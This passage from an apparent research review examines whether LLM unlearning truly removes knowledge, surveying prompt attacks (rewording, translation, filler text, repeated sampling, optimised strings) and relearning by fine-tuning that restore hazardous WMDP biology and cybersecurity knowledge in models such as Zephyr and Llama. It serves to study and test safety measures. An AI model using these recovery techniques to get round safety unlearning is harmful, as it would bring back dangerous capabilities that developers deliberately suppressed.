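Rybak and colleagues used a smaller model and made it forget 20 authors, so the two studies differ in more than their scoring rules. Still, RMU has the highest rate in one study and the lowest of these four in the other, so it is hard to trust either ranking. In both studies, other prompts brought out knowledge that plain questions missed.

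Repeating the same prompt can sometimes draw out the removed information. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so *Leak@k* (2025) tests unlearning by drawing many replies to the same question. When Rybak and colleagues drew 1,000 replies per question without refining the prompts, SimNPO's leak rate rose from 2% to 45%. A model that never learned a person's birthplace could also guess it correctly in 1,000 tries, so this test needs a comparison with a model never trained on the facts even more than a single-reply test does.

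### Other languages

Translating the questions was much less effective than rewriting them in English. Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate, 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

They warn against comparing this directly with the English rates, because here the questions were plain and a leak meant a certain amount of word overlap with the reference answer. If the models replied in the language of the question, this measure would also miss correct answers, since a reply in Arabic shares almost no words with a reference answer in English. It is also unclear how well the model could answer in these languages before unlearning, since it had learned about the authors in English. In the Harry Potter tests, the original model's Familiarity fell sharply in Spanish and Russian,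 so there was little knowledge for unlearning to hide in those languages.

### Hazardous biology

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used WMDP's biology questions to compare eight unlearning techniques on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them into ten languages, put unrelated filler text in front of them, or removed technical terms.

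One unlearning method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but adding filler text in a particular foreign language raised it to 57.3%. Filler in two other languages raised it only to about 40%, and translating the question itself left it between 29% and 33%. The researchers suggest that the filler disrupts a learned pattern of suppression.

This is cleaner evidence than the leak rates for TOFU. The filler was the same for every question and contained no biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. Nor can luck explain a score so far above 25%. ELM had therefore hidden much of the biology that it seemed to remove, and the effect appeared in all three model families. In a second set of results, Jang and colleagues report these scores (per cent correct; tinyMMLU is a 100-question version of MMLU):

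| Unlearned model | WMDP biology | With the same filler text | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 30.2 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 28.9 | 47.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 33.0 | 53.7 | 57.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.7 | 30.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.7 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TAR | 27.8 | 30.3 | 47.4 |

RMU, PB&J, and Representation Rerouting resisted the prompts and kept their models' general skills close to the original level. TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise, and a version of RMU with extra adversarial training also resisted the prompts but lowered general skills. Jang and colleagues suspect that the last four resisted partly because the models had become worse at everything.

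The two Zephyr models have nearly the same scores on tinyMMLU and on plain biology questions, but changing the prompt revealed a great deal in only one of them. A developer could not have identified that model from its intact general skills.

Even the RMU model had not lost everything. Zephyr replied with one of the four letters on 37% of the questions, and 39% of those replies were right. On the other questions, Jang and colleagues took the letter with the highest probability, which was right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

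### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filler text carries no information about the subject, but many stronger attacks search for a prompt that works, and the search can put information into the prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier attack that placed an optimised string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before every WMDP biology question and brought accuracy to nearly 55%. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right letter for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained those answers.

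This is only an upper limit, and nobody showed that the string encoded them. But Feng and colleagues also optimised a string on a small model that they had overtrained on the test questions, then gave the string to the ordinary version of the same model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though this model had no unlearning for the string to reverse. A tester cannot tell from the higher score alone whether the string supplied information about the answers or helped the model use knowledge it already had.

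The unlearned model's score also depended on the form of the answer. With the earlier attack's string, it got 53.9% when it only had to favour the right letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out, which is the form someone seeking dangerous information needs.

Multiple-choice results are especially hard to interpret when the search for a new wording uses the right answer. Rybak and colleagues rewrote 100 WMDP biology questions until the unlearned model favoured the correct letter, with success rates of 31% to 93%, depending on the unlearning method. If each rewrite produced an independent guess among four letters, at least one of ten tries would be correct 94% of the time by chance alone. The tries were not independent, because thousands of them left some models near 30%. But the search stopped at the first success, and some rewrites changed the question's meaning, so a 93% success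 rate does not show that the model retained the knowledge to answer 93% of the questions.

To limit this problem, Feng and colleagues recommend dividing the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. If the text is much longer than the prompt, the prompt probably did not contain it. They regard a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present in the model and a negative one as inconclusive.

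The same asymmetry applies to every test that changes only the question. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be hidden or gone, and a particular prompt would bring out a hidden fact one time in five (both figures are invented). If the model gives a correct answer that it could not have guessed or taken from the prompt, the fact was in the weights. If it fails to answer correctly, the chance that the fact is hidden falls only from 50% to 44%. Further failures with similar prompts add less evidence than they seem to, because a block that stops one prompt will probably stop the rest. RMU withstood every prompt that Jang and colleagues tried, yet fine-tuning can still recover much of what RMU appears to remove.

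## Fine-tuning the unlearned model to see what returns

Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model and measuring how much of the target knowledge returns. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can undo a block that no prompt gets around. It can also teach the model something new, so a tester has to find out whether a correct answer came from the old weights or from the fine-tuning text.

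### Ten harmless texts

One way to test whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge is to fine-tune it on text that does not contain the answers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this with three versions of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. One was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, another had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO, and the third had only learned to refuse questions about the subject. Refusal training does not try to remove knowledge, so the third version shows how a model with hidden knowledge behaves in the test.

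The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The researchers fine-tuned each version on a few texts from the retain set, which by definition does not overlap with the forget set, or from the forget set itself (per cent correct):

| Fine-tuning | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 10 retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| 5 forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

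Training on the ten harmless texts lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than two points. After training on 1,000 such texts, all three versions fully regained their biology ability.

Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, or about 400 more correct answers on 1,273 questions. Those texts cannot contain the answers to 400 specialist questions, so the weights must have held most of that biology all along. The RMU model's score also rose higher than that of the model trained only to refuse. The NPO model's score recovered less, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning, but that model had also lost six points on MMLU before any fine-tuning.

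In 2026 an independent analysis tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct by fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems, which are even further from biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. After fine-tuning, the RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, the NPO version from 26.8% to 49.3%, and the most resistant version only from 35.2% to 40.4%. A version unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose by 30 points, from 24.9%, so the analysis attributed this to a general improvement. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model virology or law, though. More likely, unlearning had blocked much of the model's knowledge, hazardous or not, and ordinary training lifted the block.

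### Public text on related subjects

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the full forget set. They took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure none of these paragraphs directly answered a test question.

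After fine-tuning unlearned models on this material, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, fine-tuning raised the average grade from 1.27 to 6.2. The researchers also tried unlearning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, three unlearning methods lowered Zephyr's grade from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

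These grades reflect the quality and relevance of a reply, and an unlearned model often produces garbled text. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model writing fluently again, whether or not its facts are correct.

Hu and colleagues got firmer evidence from TOFU's fictional authors. They had Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on some of the same material with every mention of one chosen book per author removed. In one case the training text named only "Promise by the Seine", and the model then completed the author's list of books with "Le Petit Sultan", as it had before unlearning. Nobody could guess one title from the other. After light unlearning, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Recovery was harder after longer unlearning, and also when relearning ran past about 40 steps.

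An experiment with lists of first names suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times, the model produced it again in all 100 test lists after 17 training steps. The model produced the pair in 23 lists when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the link between them, so making the first name probable again brought back the second.

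### Does the text have to be related?

In the experiment with names, fine-tuning on gibberish brought the pair back 9% of the time, on lists of women's names 20% of the time, and on English text ending in "Anthony" every time. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance, also found that relearning works better when the text overlaps more with the unlearned material.

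In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so one pass through each gave some models more training steps than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score, moderately related text often worked nearly as well as closely related text. For the Harry Potter model, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well.

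They argue that the form of the sentences in the relearning text matters more than their subject. On TOFU, they made a model unlearn ten authors and then asked it for the authors' full names. They tried two sets of relearning text: other questions about the same ten authors, and questions asking for the full names of different authors. The second set consistently brought back more names, even though only the first set contained them. After one run of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing even with many training steps, while the second needed only a few steps to recover names.

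If Yoon, Hong and colleagues are right, their finding strengthens the evidence for suppression, because filler text and other people's names cannot supply the answers. It also suggests that the block was partly tied to a sentence pattern. Relearning recovered much less when the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning.

Researchers knew of similar effects long before language models. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a neural network on new, unrelated associations usually improves its imperfect recall of old ones. They attributed this to the very large number of directions in which a network's weights can move.

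### A capable model also learns quickly

Many relearning tests train the model on the forget set itself and measure how fast its score rises. The score might also rise quickly for a model that never had the target knowledge. A model with a good command of ordinary biology, chemistry and English has most of what it needs to learn from a paper on hazardous biology, and it may pick up the new facts within a few training steps. Fast relearning could then come from the general skills that the developer deliberately preserved.

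*BLADE* (2026) reports that its proposed unlearning method performs worse after the model trains for one pass on TOFU's forget set. But the forget set contains all the answers, so a model that had never seen it would also learn some of them. The drop in performance can therefore show how well the method protects against someone who already has the material, but not how much of the material was still in the weights.

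A comparison model makes such results easier to interpret. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several models on TOFU's forget set, including one retrained without that data. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the answers quickly, while the retrained model learned them more slowly. The model unlearned with the paper's own method fell in between. All the models saw the same text, so the extra speed of the unlearned models suggests that they retained something from before unlearning.

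An unlearned model can recover either more or less than a model that never saw the forgotten material. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained from scratch without the class of images to be forgotten, which was feasible because the generators are small. It then trained each model for 50 steps on 20 examples of that class. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results show why no fixed relearning speed can count as proof of hidden knowledge.

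Training a comparison model for hazardous biology is expensive. The held-out recovery test doesn't need one because the tester measures something different.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger call their test Retraining on T (RTT), after the set of facts used for training. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning all but one of them would not help anyone guess the last.
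2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

A fast learner will quickly learn T whether or not it knew those facts before, but it cannot learn V from T, because T contains no information about V. However, if unlearning only made the model avoid a certain kind of answer, training on T can reverse that habit for both sets, since the model unlearned them together. *Free-Lunch Learning* describes the same effect in people, who seem to recall other words of a forgotten language after relearning a few. The paper also proves that the effect must occur in network models that store each association across many connections.

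Deeb and Roger built four datasets of four-option questions:

| Dataset | Subject | How they separated T from V | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Random split | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | Different groups of subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Random split after removing overlapping questions | Pretraining |
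| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Random split | Fine-tuning |

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. To make the WMDP questions independent, a filter removed duplicates, questions that relied on the same facts, and questions that tested a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. It left only 785 of 3,260 questions, although most of those it removed had been flagged by mistake.

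The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on sentences that state wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the later fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method had to make the model forget the fact itself and not just one wording of it. The researchers fine-tuned with six learning rates and two choices of V, and used the learning rate that recovered the most.

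They report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same training, so the ratio accounts for any general benefit of practising the question format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retained material. The rate stayed high in most runs that allowed larger losses of general skills. Deeb and Roger also tested the released RMU version of Zephyr and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped.

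A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how many of the facts survived, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, for a rate of 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 45 and 36.6 points, so the unlearned model has about 81% of the original's knowledge. A model with none of the facts would still have a recovery rate of 36% by guessing. The correction is small at high recovery rates and grows as the rate falls.

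### Checking the test itself

The test fails if a model can learn something about V from T. To check for this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its accuracy reached 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. But this was the highest score they could get, and scores on 157 questions vary by several points by chance, so training on T had taught the model almost nothing about V.

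This check covers only the birthdays, since no one has a version of Llama 3 trained without 20th-century history. A model can also work out some real dates from other facts. One question asks when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, and a model that had lost that date could infer it if it still knew the year Franco died. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore reflect general knowledge not targeted for removal. But inference would have to account for nearly all of the original model's accuracy to produce a rate of 88%, which is hard to believe for exact years.

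The test also fails if it misses facts that are still there. To check for this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew was hiding individual facts. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it the birthdays until it got 98% right, so the first half had to hold the facts. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, so this training could only block the facts, not remove them. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model could not succeed by blocking birthdays in general.

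Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on those to be kept. Training on T then quickly raised accuracy on V to 83%. The test therefore recovered most of the hidden facts, even though only some of the birthdays were hidden. Deeb and Roger caution that hiding may work differently in a model that wasn't deliberately built to hide facts.

They also tried RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training times, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An attacker who gives up after one setting fails can easily conclude that the ability is gone when the model only resists fine-tuning at that setting.

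### The birthdays that did not return

The main exception is the dataset of invented birthdays. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so very little had come back. These two cases are direct evidence that a model can lose facts and keep its general skills.

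Deeb and Roger suspect that the difference depends on when the model learned the facts. Fine-tuning may make only shallow changes, which unlearning can reverse more easily than the results of pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning methods look more effective than they would be on hazardous biology. But the model had also learned the titles that Hu and colleagues recovered through fine-tuning, so unlearning does not always completely remove facts learned late.

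In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning recovered the facts after unlearning. A reviewer's question led the researchers to discover the duplicates, and replacing them reversed the result for two of the three methods. Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports the older finding that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset, which no longer holds for the birthdays. With only one dataset of this kind, it's too early to say how general the exception is.

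### How a high or low score can mislead

A reader of Roger's essay suggested that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap that indicates what was removed, and a little training on the novels might then let the model recover the rest. The reply in the discussion was that an attacker could use that gap too. By Deeb and Roger's definition, a gap that lets someone work out the missing facts still contains information about them, so a high score would be correct.

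Low scores are harder to interpret because the test relies on T and V sharing a block, so it can miss facts that a method has hidden separately. Testing the model built to hide birthdays one by one only partly resolves this problem, because all its blocks were in the same half of the network and came from the same procedure.

Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that after the weights of a simple linear neural network have decayed, relearning some associations makes recall of the others worse. If every weight shrank to a tenth of its old value, the network would have lost no information, because multiplying them all by ten would restore it exactly. But training on a few associations would not bring back the rest.

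A model may also fail to relearn because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attack raised accuracy by 27 points in the model unlearned with RMU and by 30 in the one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, so someone who checked only the hazardous questions could mistake this damage for successful removal.

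Developers could also train a model to resist fine-tuning. One example from the discussion of Roger's essay is a model that recalls hazardous facts only after a password and that no known fine-tuning method can unlock. The facts would still be in the weights, but the held-out recovery test would not detect them. Existing methods do not make models this resistant. TAR, which is designed to withstand tampering, fails against LoRA fine-tuning, and RepNoise fails when the fine-tuning uses the right learning rate. As such methods improve, a low recovery score will become weaker evidence that the facts are gone.

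Skills such as coding are harder to test this way, because a model that trained on half of a set of programming tasks and then did better on the other half might have recovered an old skill or learned a new one. Roger is somewhat more hopeful in his essay than the paper is. He argues that most skills rely on information, such as the syntax of Python, which developers could remove and test like other facts. But the 88% figure for hazardous material comes from a dataset with its skill-based questions removed, so it may not apply to a model's ability to carry out a dangerous task.

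### A method aimed at what fine-tuning restores slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why relearning works so well. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

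Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share of a change that relearning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × t)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, t is the number of relearning steps, and c is a positive constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in one component, it will have reversed only about 3% of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance.

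Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. The researchers added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that trains part of each layer to produce outputs at right angles to its original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters shared directions out of the weight updates, and compared it with SAM, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. These are the results of the held-out recovery test on WMDP cybersecurity questions (per cent):

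| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After training on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

Adding MCU to plain RMU made little difference. Replacing RMU with MLP Breaking and CIR brought a large improvement, and adding MCU to those brought a smaller one. SAM did better still on these questions, although MCU did better on biology and dates. The datasets had only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and V was a fifth of each, or about 41 and 29 questions. Differences of a few points between the best methods may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and RMU is too large for that.

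*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar result for a different method. Training on part of the forget set recovered little beyond that part. The best models of Xiao and colleagues lost less than one point on MMLU. A model can therefore keep its general skills without quickly recovering what it unlearned.

It is less clear whether these models have lost the knowledge. The researchers theorize that the changes last because fine-tuning reverses them slowly, but fine-tuning could also be slow to reverse a change that only blocks access to the knowledge. They tried a stronger attack, which trained the unlearned model on T to reproduce the original model's activations. After this attack, accuracy on V reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology in models unlearned with MCU, compared with 58.6% and 64.7% in models unlearned with gradient ascent. That makes a simple block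 less likely. But they did not test MCU against jailbreaks or rounding the weights, so hidden knowledge could still come out in another way.

### When the right letter is not a right answer

Most of these experiments count an answer as recovered when the model gives the correct letter the highest probability. The independent analysis of six Llama models also checked whether the model's written reasoning supported the answer, on questions where a model had switched from a wrong letter to the right one. The reasoning supported the answer in 40% of cases for the RMU model and 47% for a variant. In the other cases, it contradicted the answer, made no sense or otherwise failed to support it.

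Those figures come mainly from a different intervention, which removes one direction from the model's activations without changing its weights. A smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, but the person doing it knew which model had produced each text.

Much of the bad reasoning came from damage that unlearning had done to the models' writing, so the low percentages do not mean that the other half of the recovery was luck. Even on questions that the two unlearned models had answered correctly throughout, their reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. They contradicted themselves in 30% to 37% of their replies to these questions, while the original Llama model did so in about 7% of its replies.

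Multiple-choice accuracy is still a good way to detect information in the weights, because a model without that information would not keep choosing the right letter on held-out questions. But it is a poor measure of how useful the model would be to an attacker, who needs a correct explanation. Hu and colleagues found the same gap with RMU. Relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences correctly.

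## What happens when general skills are allowed to fall

The argument that unlearning only suppresses hazardous knowledge depends on the assumption that removing it would damage a model's general skills. If so, protecting those skills may prevent unlearning methods from removing anything, and unlearning without that protection should permanently remove the target knowledge. Researchers can test this by making unlearning stronger, accepting the damage, and then trying to recover the knowledge.

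### Stronger unlearning, similar recovery

Deeb and Roger tested this with RMU on their dataset of 20th-century dates. They lowered α, the weight on RMU's retain term, from 1,000 to 0, which protected general skills less and less, and ran the held-out recovery test on the resulting models.

As α fell, accuracy on the dates dropped well before accuracy on the retained material did. At a strong enough setting, accuracy on the retained material also fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Yet fine-tuning on some of the dates still brought accuracy on the others back to a high level, so the model still held most of the facts it was supposed to lose, even after it had become useless in general.

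The researchers also repeated their main experiment for all three unlearning methods, raising the permitted drop in performance on the retained material from 5% to 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit). Facts from pretraining still came back after large drops in general performance, and often even when the training had no retain loss. Deeb and Roger conclude that preserving general skills is not what prevents these methods from removing information.

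This may be because, with α at 0, RMU trains the model only to push its activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. The model can do this by sending the same meaningless signal to its later layers for every input. Its scores would then collapse in every subject, but any facts stored in those layers would remain. Stronger unlearning would disrupt more subjects without removing more of those facts.

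Damaging a model's general skills does not guarantee that it stops showing the target knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied LLMU, an older method, to Zephyr-7B, the model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. Its accuracy on hazardous biology fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%.

The opposite also happens, as with the invented birthdays that mostly did not return although the model had kept its general skills.

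### A model that seemed to have lost everything

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by how much else the model loses and whether the loss lasts. They call forgetting catastrophic if scores fall steeply on both the forget set and the retain set. They call it reversible if brief fine-tuning restores the forget-set score to near its original value. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

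Their clearest case of reversible, catastrophic forgetting is Yi-6B, an open model with about six billion parameters. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. The researchers applied plain gradient ascent in 100 rounds, each with a different batch of these texts. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left it at zero. Reworded inputs, a jailbreak and five examples from the forget set each raised it to no more than 0.03%. Fine-tuning restored accuracy to 78.2%.

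In earlier experiments, rounding the weights reversed unlearning because unlearning had barely changed them. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent, the weights had probably changed too much for rounding to restore the knowledge. The model's general skills had also collapsed. A developer who tried only rounding and new prompts would have found no trace of the knowledge and could easily have mistaken this for removal.

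It is less clear what the fine-tuning restored. Accuracy on running text is presumably the share of next words that the model predicts correctly, and much of that depends on ordinary knowledge of English and programming languages. A model with intact general skills would get many of the words right even if it had never seen these abstracts. A score of zero therefore means that the model could no longer predict text at all, and a large part of the recovery must be general ability.

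Xu and colleagues also varied the text they used for fine-tuning. These are the resulting accuracies on the forget set (per cent), with the amount of text given as a share of the forget set's size:

| Amount of text | Forget-set text | Retain-set text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

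The first column is weak evidence about hidden knowledge because the model was shown the answers. In some other runs, relearning on the forget set raised accuracy above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had usefully reorganised the model's representations, but extra training on the same texts would also explain the gain.

Training on unrelated text cannot reteach the abstracts, but it raised accuracy on them to 65.7%. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set. The two sets may not be equally easy to predict, but the comparison suggests that general language ability could account for nearly all of that recovery. Without a model never trained on the abstracts, we can't tell how much of the remaining 13 points reflects knowledge of them.

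The general skills themselves give firmer evidence. Xu and colleagues tested Yi-6B on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model can hardly ever solve by guessing. They used 100 rounds of gradient ascent at different learning rates and then fine-tuned on the forget set (per cent correct):

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
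|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| Learning rate 0.000005, unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| The same model, relearned | 80.0 | 64.9 | 70.2 | 39.9 |
| Learning rate 0.00003, unlearned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| The same model, relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 0.0 |

At the lower learning rate, brief training on abstracts and code took the model from solving no mathematics problems to solving as many as before unlearning. That training could not have taught it school mathematics from nothing, so the skill must have survived in the weights, and unlearning had only suppressed it. Since a model can keep general skills that it appears to have lost, their apparent loss is weak evidence that the target knowledge is gone.

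The same thing happened when mathematics was the target. After six rounds of gradient ascent on mathematical texts, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 80.1% to zero, and relearning raised it to 83.2%.

### When the skills do not come back

At the higher learning rate, Yi-6B recovered almost nothing. This is poor evidence about the target knowledge in particular, though the unlearning may have destroyed it. A working model without that knowledge would have predicted much of the forget set's wording before training on it, and would have learned something from the training. Yi-6B could do neither, so its ability to process text had broken down. The broken versions of Llama 3.1 8B had recovered little for the same reason.

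Relearning may have added to the damage. In another run at the higher rate, Yi-6B still solved 32.2% of the mathematics problems after six rounds of NPO with extra protection for the retain set. Relearning reduced this to 1.6%. A gentler attempt might have restored more, so the forgetting was shown to be irreversible only under the procedure the researchers used.

Xu and colleagues looked for a sign inside the model that would predict recovery. They run the same texts through the original and the changed model and, in each layer, find the two directions along which the original activations vary most. They then measure how far the average activation has moved along these directions:

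distance = (1/L) × Σ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

Here L is the number of layers, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the movements in layer i. The paper also compares the main direction of variation before and after, the overlap between the two sets of activations, and how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

For Yi-6B, the distance separated the outcomes well. Averaged over four runs, it was 11.5 after unlearning at the lower learning rate and 1.4 after relearning. At the higher rate, it was 133 after unlearning and still 105 after relearning. Accuracy was close to zero in both unlearned models, so the distance showed a difference that accuracy did not.

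Distance predicted recovery less well across methods. After gradient ascent had moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations by 2.56, relearning raised its forget-set accuracy from zero to 77.2%. Another version, unlearned with NPO at a higher learning rate, had moved only 1.26, yet it recovered less, with relearning raising its accuracy from 20.6% to 43.6%. The distance measures how much the activations have moved, not whether they still carry a given fact.

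The researchers did find what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage, using a version of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights. In one Yi-6B test, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on retain-set text raised it only to 46.9%. Retain-set accuracy had dropped from 65.5% to 55.9%, a modest but not negligible loss. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base gave similar results with unrelated text.

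These tests withheld the forget set, which makes them a fairer search for hidden knowledge but a weaker attack. The Yi-6B test used half as much retain-set text as there was text in the forget set. In the earlier experiment with retain-set text, an amount equal to 30% of the forget set restored 11.2% accuracy, and an amount equal to all of it restored 75.9%. A limited recovery may therefore only mean that the fine-tuning stopped too early.

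### Was there really no loss?

So far, "intact" and "damaged" have meant high and low scores on broad tests. These can miss losses close to the target, as Li and colleagues' results for individual MMLU subjects under RMU show (per cent correct, before and after):

| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
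| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Two of the three models fell to about the level of guessing in virology. If all 57 MMLU subjects count equally, virology and computer security alone account for about 0.8 points of Zephyr's one-point drop. The model would therefore be less useful to a virology student, even though its overall score barely fell.

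The problem also occurs with non-hazardous subjects. When Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn international and professional law, its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The MMLU average fell by about four points. Unlearning economics did less harm to the related subject of econometrics, where the score fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

Łucki and colleagues restored most of this model's hazardous biology knowledge with ten harmless texts, so RMU had only hidden it. The loss in virology therefore doesn't show that RMU removed that knowledge, even if we accept the entanglement premise. More likely, RMU blocked too much. Its retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the training little basis for separating dangerous virology from introductory virology.

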